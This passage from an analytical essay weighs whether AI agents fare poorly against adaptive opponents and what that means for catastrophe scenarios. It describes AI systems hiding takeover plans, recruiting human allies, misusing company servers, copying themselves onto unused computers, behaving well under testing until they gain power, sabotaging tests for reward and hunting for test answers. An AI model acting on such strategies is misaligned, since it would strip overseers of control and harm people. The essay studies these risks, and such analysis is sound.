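Professional athletes are evidence of how well people can learn to play against an opponent. In laboratory games that call for a mixed strategy, a group's overall choices often come close to equilibrium while individual players depart from it. The tennis players and penalty takers in the studies Foster cites came closer to equilibrium than those individuals did. One sign of equilibrium play is that a player's options succeed equally often. A penalty taker who scores 85% of the time on the left and 70% on the right should kick left more often, until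 goalkeepers adjust and the two rates meet.

These athletes play for high stakes and learn the result of each attempt within seconds. The matching pennies subjects, who nearly all went for the largest prize, had no such practice. Professional sport also weeds out players who are easy to predict, so practice may not fully explain the athletes' skill. The six language models did about as well as the matching pennies subjects, so they are probably worse than people who mix strategies for a living.

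### Where formulas beat people

When cues are weak, people may do poorly, but a machine may still be able to do better. Kahneman and Klein describe a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgments with simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

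Much of the formulas' advantage comes from judging similar cases the same way, which clinicians sometimes fail to do. In a 1970 study, Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a separate formula to imitate each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

This is evidence that other methods can do better on a task that trained people do poorly. But the formulas were still often wrong, and they need conditions that many adversarial and unverifiable settings lack. Kahneman and Klein's list of conditions includes a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. A bank making personal loans has thousands of similar cases and finds out which borrowers default, whereas a diplomat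 negotiating a peace treaty has few similar cases, and the other side may read about those cases and change its approach.

### Does a longer horizon erase the advantage?

Barak and Edelman offer a more general reason to expect a low ceiling in long-term strategy, which they compare to weather forecasting. A large computer simulation predicts the next few days far better than a rule of thumb does, but its lead shrinks as the date gets further away. For a particular day next summer, the best anyone can do is report how often it has rained on that date. They expect decisions in business and politics to follow the same pattern, because the results depend on many people who are hard to predict.

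Greater ability can still extend the horizon, though with diminishing returns. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately would then extend useful forecasts by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately would extend them by about twenty.

Barak and Edelman compare two ways of running a company with AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Its human boss can follow the reasoning and later check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might pursue a strategy too intricate to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has worked through the possible replies. The company would have to follow the whole plan blindly to get any benefit. Barak and Edelman think such plans would rarely work in an unpredictable world, and that sensible boards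 wouldn't trust them anyway.

But an AI chief executive could pursue a distant goal without planning like a chess program. It could take short steps better or faster than a person would, much as a sailor who can't predict the wind two weeks ahead crosses the ocean by correcting course every few minutes. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, where Barak and Edelman also posted the essay, similarly argued that an AI system with no advantage in complex long-term plans would choose simple short-term ones, such as using its engineering skill to hack into computer networks.

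Another commenter there, Vanessa Kosoy, objected to the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather. Such systems tend to settle into a stable long-run pattern, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing and are probably far from any physical limit. Barak replied that a simple rule can predict the steady part of such growth and the rest is noise in the long run. His reply covers who can predict growth better but leaves open who can grow faster. If two companies start at the same size and grow by 5% and 4% a year, a simple rule predicts both well, but after thirty years the faster one is about a third larger.

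### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Dal Bó and colleagues matched men's scores with their later jobs and earnings. The table shows each group's average score, in standard deviations above the average for all men, and its average annual earnings in Swedish kronor.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Earnings |
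|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. A score 0.85 standard deviations above average is higher than about 80% of men's scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

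A LessWrong commenter explained that this doesn't follow if leadership also requires other qualities. Suppose success depends equally on four unrelated qualities, such as intelligence, charm, stamina and knowledge of the industry, and boards choose the best person in a thousand overall. Because very few people are exceptional at all four, the people chosen would average only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though more of it would have helped each of them.

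The comparison between jobs may also reflect how people enter them. Medical schools select students largely by grades and tests, so doctors would score well even if their daily work required less intelligence. Chief executives of larger companies score higher, which could mean that intelligence helps or that large companies prefer candidates from selective universities.

Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would pay chief executives so much if they could do better by hiring smarter ones. But boards can hire for a skill only if they can recognise it, and Barak and Edelman themselves say that people disagree, even in hindsight, about how good chief executives such as Jack Welch of General Electric were. So the high pay companies offer the people available doesn't show how much better a chief executive could be.

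In the discussion, Edelman agreed that the argument about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. The data also cover only the human range. Even if an extra standard deviation makes little difference between two Swedish executives, a system that differs from both in other ways might have a large advantage.

### Small edges, speed and copies

A small edge can decide a long contest if it applies often enough. Suppose an agent has a 52% chance of beating its rival in each of a series of separate, equally important decisions. It would win most of 11 decisions about 55% of the time, but most of 1,000 decisions about 89% of the time. A trader or an online shop might make a thousand such decisions in a week. A prime minister makes only a few that could determine whether a government survives, so luck matters much more.

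Speed lets an agent make more decisions, and it may also help it persuade people. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence gives much advantage in persuasion, because even a clever person struggles to talk a child out of a toy. AI has since persuaded people better than elite debaters did, but it lost that lead when researchers limited it to human speed and message length. So Barak and Edelman may have been partly right about intelligence but underestimated AI.

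Copies and memory could supply practice that no single person can get. A manager who handles three mergers in a career learns little from them, whereas copies of one agent working for a thousand companies could, if those companies allowed it, compare the results of hundreds. Models also learn from far more text than people do. By Barak and Edelman's estimate, a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, so a model that trains on a trillion tokens reads as much as the worker would in 500,000 years. (The essay puts it at 5 million years, which seems to be a slip.)

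In Kahneman and Klein's terms, copying an agent can supply more practice, but practice helps only where reliable cues already exist. If mergers succeed mostly through luck, an agent will learn little from a thousand of them beyond the average success rate, which a human manager could look up.

### What the human record does to each limit

Human results suggest that only some tasks have a low ceiling for everyone. If distant political events contain almost no usable pattern, both agents and people will forecast them badly. Poker is different, because professional players and specialised programs have shown that skill is possible.

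The claim that agents are more limited than people is hardest to defend where people barely beat chance, because agents can't do much worse. AI systems have also matched the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The claim is more plausible where people have real skill. For example, human researchers could answer the questions that the research agents could not.

The human record may best support the claim that agents gain no decisive advantage over people who have their own AI tools. If nobody can predict far ahead, even a much more capable planner has little advantage. But human results show only what people have achieved so far, and simple formulas have beaten trained clinicians at tasks the clinicians had practised for years. Fund managers' results are even weaker evidence of a ceiling, because the managers mostly compete with one another.

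A better test would compare weaker and stronger AI systems on the same forecasts over one week, six months and five years. If Barak and Edelman are right, the stronger system's lead should shrink towards zero as the horizon grows. The five-year forecasts would take five years to score, but researchers could start with simulated worlds and vary how random they are. Barak and Edelman call for related work on how unpredictability affects models of different complexity. A lead that lasted over long horizons would count against their argument, but it would give someone a decisive advantage only if it were large or applied to a great many decisions.

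## Would an AI catastrophe require defeating people who fight back?

Some AI catastrophes would require AI systems, or people using them, to keep outmanoeuvring alert opponents, while others would need only speed, surprise or people's consent. If agents do badly against opponents who adapt, an attempt to win a long struggle for power is less likely to succeed, but that weakness might do nothing to prevent an accident or a gradual handover of control.

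The table sorts five scenarios by the opposition they would meet. The answers are rough judgments, because none of these events has happened on a catastrophic scale.

| Scenario | Who is the opponent? | Can the opponent adapt in time? | How many failures can the AI or attacker survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict between AI systems and humanity | Governments, armies and companies, with any AI that stays on their side | Yes, if they notice the preparations | Few, once the conflict is open |
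| AI systems gain power in stages | Developers, security teams, courts and regulators | Often, because early stages give warning | Many small ones, if people treat them as isolated faults |
| People use AI to make a biological weapon | Suppliers and police before the attack, health services after it | Before the attack, only if they detect the plot | One can end a plot, but other groups can still try |
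| People gradually lose influence to AI | Nobody in particular | There may be years to respond, but resisting is costly | There is no single attempt to defeat |
| An accident in a system people depend on | Nobody | Only if the failure spreads slowly | Each failure is itself the harm |

### Repeated attempts

An attacker's chances depend heavily on the consequences of failure. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If failures have no consequences, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

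Now suppose that each attempt also has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, because the police arrest the attackers or a company shuts the agent down. That leaves a 75% chance that the attacker fails and can try again. The overall chance of success is

0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.75² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 20%.

Planning twenty attempts gives a 19.9% chance of overall success, and planning more can't raise it above 20%. Either doubling the chance of success per attempt or halving the chance that an attempt ends the campaign would raise the total to 33%.

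Defenders who learn from each failed attack can do even better without catching anyone. If each failure halves the attacker's next chance of success, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total chance that the attacker ever succeeds stays below 10%, no matter how many attempts they make.

This protection is much weaker against separate attackers. If five groups each have a 20% chance of success, and catching one doesn't stop the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. Copies of an AI agent may count as one attacker or many. An organisation that runs all the copies can stop them together, as AISI did when it ended its runs within an hour of an alert, but nobody can do that with copies of an open-weight model on computers around the world.

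### Open conflict

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers what would happen if AI systems with human-like planning and research skills tried to overthrow humanity together, leaving aside why they would. He argues that they wouldn't need to be smarter than people, because there could be enough of them to win.

His estimate starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training a human-level system takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The same amount of computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

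In Karnofsky's scenario, most of the AI systems' plan happens before anyone fights back. Companies deploy more and more of the systems because doing so is profitable, and the systems mostly behave well while they wait. They then need somewhere to run that people can't easily shut down. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, or could pretend to do a company's work while using its servers for something else. He compares this strategy to a revolution, in which rebels avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they can win together.

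Waiting avoids the consequences of failed attempts, but keeping the plan secret is itself a contest with people who may be looking for it. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plan in a year, there would be about 300 exposures a year. Karnofsky expects some such incidents but doubts they would make the world stop using AI. Recruiting allies might also be harder than it sounds. AI has out-persuaded professional canvassers in short chats, but it was asking for donations of up to £1, which is very different from asking people to betray humanity.

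The assumption that AI systems would act together matters most. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies and governments would not help if all their AI systems were on the same side. If half of those systems stayed loyal to people, the two sides would be much less unevenly matched in numbers. He also doesn't think people would be safe if they ran only a few AI systems, because one that escaped could copy itself onto all the computers people had left unused.

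### Power gained in stages

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doesn't assume a sudden jump in ability or a single dominant AI system. He breaks the danger into six steps and estimates the chance of each by 2070, given the steps before it:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% |
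| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them look attractive enough to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

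Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith stresses that the numbers are unstable, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The proposed limit mainly affects the fifth step, where AI systems would have to keep winning after people had seen a trillion dollars of damage. If the limit lowered the estimate for that step from 40% to 20%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. The limit would have less effect on whether anyone can build such systems, because the definition requires them to beat people only at some tasks that bring power. An AI system that was superb at engineering and hacking could qualify without being a good strategist.

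Carlsmith acknowledges that people could respond to an early failure by recalling products, passing laws or signing treaties. He also notes that an AI system that outperforms the best individual workers won't necessarily outperform the best organisations, which will have AI of their own. But he argues that a power-seeking system would try to stop people from correcting it. He compares ordinary accidents, by contrast, to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

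Carlsmith gives several reasons why early warnings might not be enough. A more capable system can better predict which attempts people will catch, so visible misbehaviour may become rarer even if nobody has fixed the cause. Training that punishes lies may teach a system to tell only lies that people can't detect. Some companies or governments may carry on because they expect to gain from taking the risk. He notes that climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

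### A biological attack

A group using AI to make a biological weapon would need to go unnoticed until the release, but it wouldn't have to win a long argument or keep control of a computer network for months. After the release, the disease would spread without further strategy from the group. Health services could adapt with tests, treatments and vaccines, but many people might already be ill by then.

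The preparation does give defenders some chances to intervene. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that besides information, such a group needs materials, access to specialised equipment, and practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. They recommend improving the screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and having trusted experts test these safeguards.

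Those measures raise the chance that a failed attempt ends the plot, which is probably valuable because a group that can keep trying is more likely to succeed eventually. They protect less well if AI makes the work feasible for many more groups, because arresting one group doesn't stop the others.

### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI system has to plot against anyone. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI filled those roles, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want.

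They compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. If a government got 90% of its revenue from companies run by AI, a general strike would cost it little, and it would have less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. Each AI system in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

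People might see all this happening and still fail to stop it. A company that kept human managers could lose business to a cheaper rival, and a country that restricted AI could fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

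*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. Unrest or a collapse in consumer spending might slow AI development and give people time to regain some control. Kulveit and colleagues' case also depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role. But an AI agent that was only as good as a manager could still replace one if it cost a tenth as much.

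### Accidents

An accident involves no opponent and no plan. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most AI accidents to cause local damage, which gives each country a reason to regulate its own use of AI. They cite self-driving cars, where Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. They acknowledge that this works less well when people can't tell what caused the harm, as with social media.

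Accidents could spread much further if many organisations used the same model. Suppose a hundred hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious scheduling failure on a given day. The chance that all hundred fail together is practically zero if the failures are unrelated, but could be as high as 1% if they share one fault in one model. A fast-spreading failure could also reach every hospital before anyone understood it well enough to correct it.

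Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis leaves out military AI. If a program mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, officers could have only minutes to find the error, and a mistaken response could start a war.

### People aided by AI

Barak and Edelman argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI tools, not with unaided people. An AI system with a long-term goal, such as taking over the world, would face people who had AI systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or finding a flaw in a program. It would therefore have to be stronger than the people of the future with all their tools.

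Barak and Edelman conclude that a powerful AI system with long-term goals would not be enough to cause a loss of control. Such systems would also have to be so much better in several key fields that any organisation using only AI with short-term goals was at a severe disadvantage. They doubt that long-term systems would have this advantage, mainly because they expect extra intelligence to help less and less with distant goals. They also think developers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system and give those to people.

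If they are right, people could prevent or deter attacks by AI, much as locks and the threat of prison discourage burglars. They suggest, for example, using AI to write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would also help against human criminals. Their argument depends on at least three assumptions.

**The AI on people's side has to stay loyal.** Barak and Edelman think that training on short tasks doesn't encourage a model to form long-term schemes. Suppose a coding model writes the tests for its own future work. It could sabotage a test today to get an easy reward tomorrow, but if training rewards each task separately, it has no incentive to accept a lower reward today. This reasoning weakens as developers train agents on longer tasks, because the reward covers longer plans. Barak and Edelman also acknowledge that short-term training might accidentally produce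 long-term goals.

Short-term goals don't guarantee obedience either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, a very short-term goal. But an agent that only wants test answers has no obvious reason to join a revolt, so this kind of disloyalty is quite different from what Karnofsky describes.

**Defenders have to adopt AI in time.** This is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect organisations to adopt AI slowly. They concede in the Knight Institute essay that attackers can skip this delay. They also say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and will be at real risk. People aided by AI may be a strong opponent on average, but an attacker can choose a hospital that has no AI defences.

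**Attack must not outpace defence.** Whether it does probably differs between fields. Software companies can search their own code before an attacker does and send a repair to millions of computers, but a health service can't send out immunity in the same way. Proofs that software is secure also wouldn't stop a disease or keep a government dependent on its citizens.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main defence. The usual alternative, nonproliferation, tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that it depends on a single barrier, which will fail when somebody leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

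Fraudulent emails illustrate their approach. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user wants to advertise shoes or steal passwords, so a model can't reliably refuse the harmful requests. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud after the email is written, whether a person or a model wrote it, and if one of these defenses fails, another may still work.

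They also point to programs that automatically search software for flaws. For years, these programs have found flaws on a scale that people can't match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained a great deal because they had better access to their own systems. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was much rougher, with 15-year-olds able to take down major shopping sites while defenders caught up. This kind of resilience works when a society can withstand the early attacks and learn from them.

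A catastrophe that killed most people would leave few to learn from it. Resilience includes measures that reduce the chance of harm, such as screening and early warning, but they have to be in place before the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan describe governments' record on this as underwhelming. They blame the difficulty of coordinating policy across many agencies, which makes a ban on releasing certain models look easier.

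The journalist Derek Thompson favours stronger government action because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its developers don't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defences such as secure hospitals help wherever the danger comes from. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It also argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks, which puts it closer to Kapoor and Narayanan on this point than its title suggests.

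The disagreement is sharper over AI systems that seek power themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with more. Carlsmith worries about a system that detects that it is being tested and behaves well until it has more power. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that researchers can examine a model's internal workings. Researchers can also freeze a copy of a model and test it as often as they like, which is the kind of access that helped the ring attacker beat KataGo. They lose that access if the dangerous model belongs to somebody else.

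Some of the proposed measures could also backfire. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that releasing open models would help defenders if AI develops as they expect, but might make a far more capable AI system harder to control.

### What the limit would change

The proposed limit would help most against a takeover in stages, because each stage after the first would have to succeed against people who had already seen the damage. It would help less in an open conflict, where agents that couldn't outwit a general might still win through numbers. But the agents would first have to hide their preparations, which would be harder if they were weak against alert opponents.

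The amount of protection also depends on which limit is real. If agents do badly by any standard, even people without AI would be safer. If agents merely lack a decisive advantage over people using AI, only people whose own AI works and stays loyal are protected. A well-equipped bank's ability to fight off an agent would not protect a hospital with old software from the same agent.

The limit would make little difference to a biological attack, because human attackers could supply the strategy and use AI for the technical work. It would also have little effect on most of the gradual scenario. Agents too weak at strategy to replace presidents and chief executives might still take over the work that gives everyone else bargaining power.

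If agents do poorly at work that nobody can check, this could even make accidents more likely, because people who rely on them may not notice the mistakes. Suppose an agent plans maintenance for a national power grid and saves money by postponing inspections of parts that rarely fail. The accounts would look better every year, and nobody would have a reason to intervene until several of those parts failed at once.
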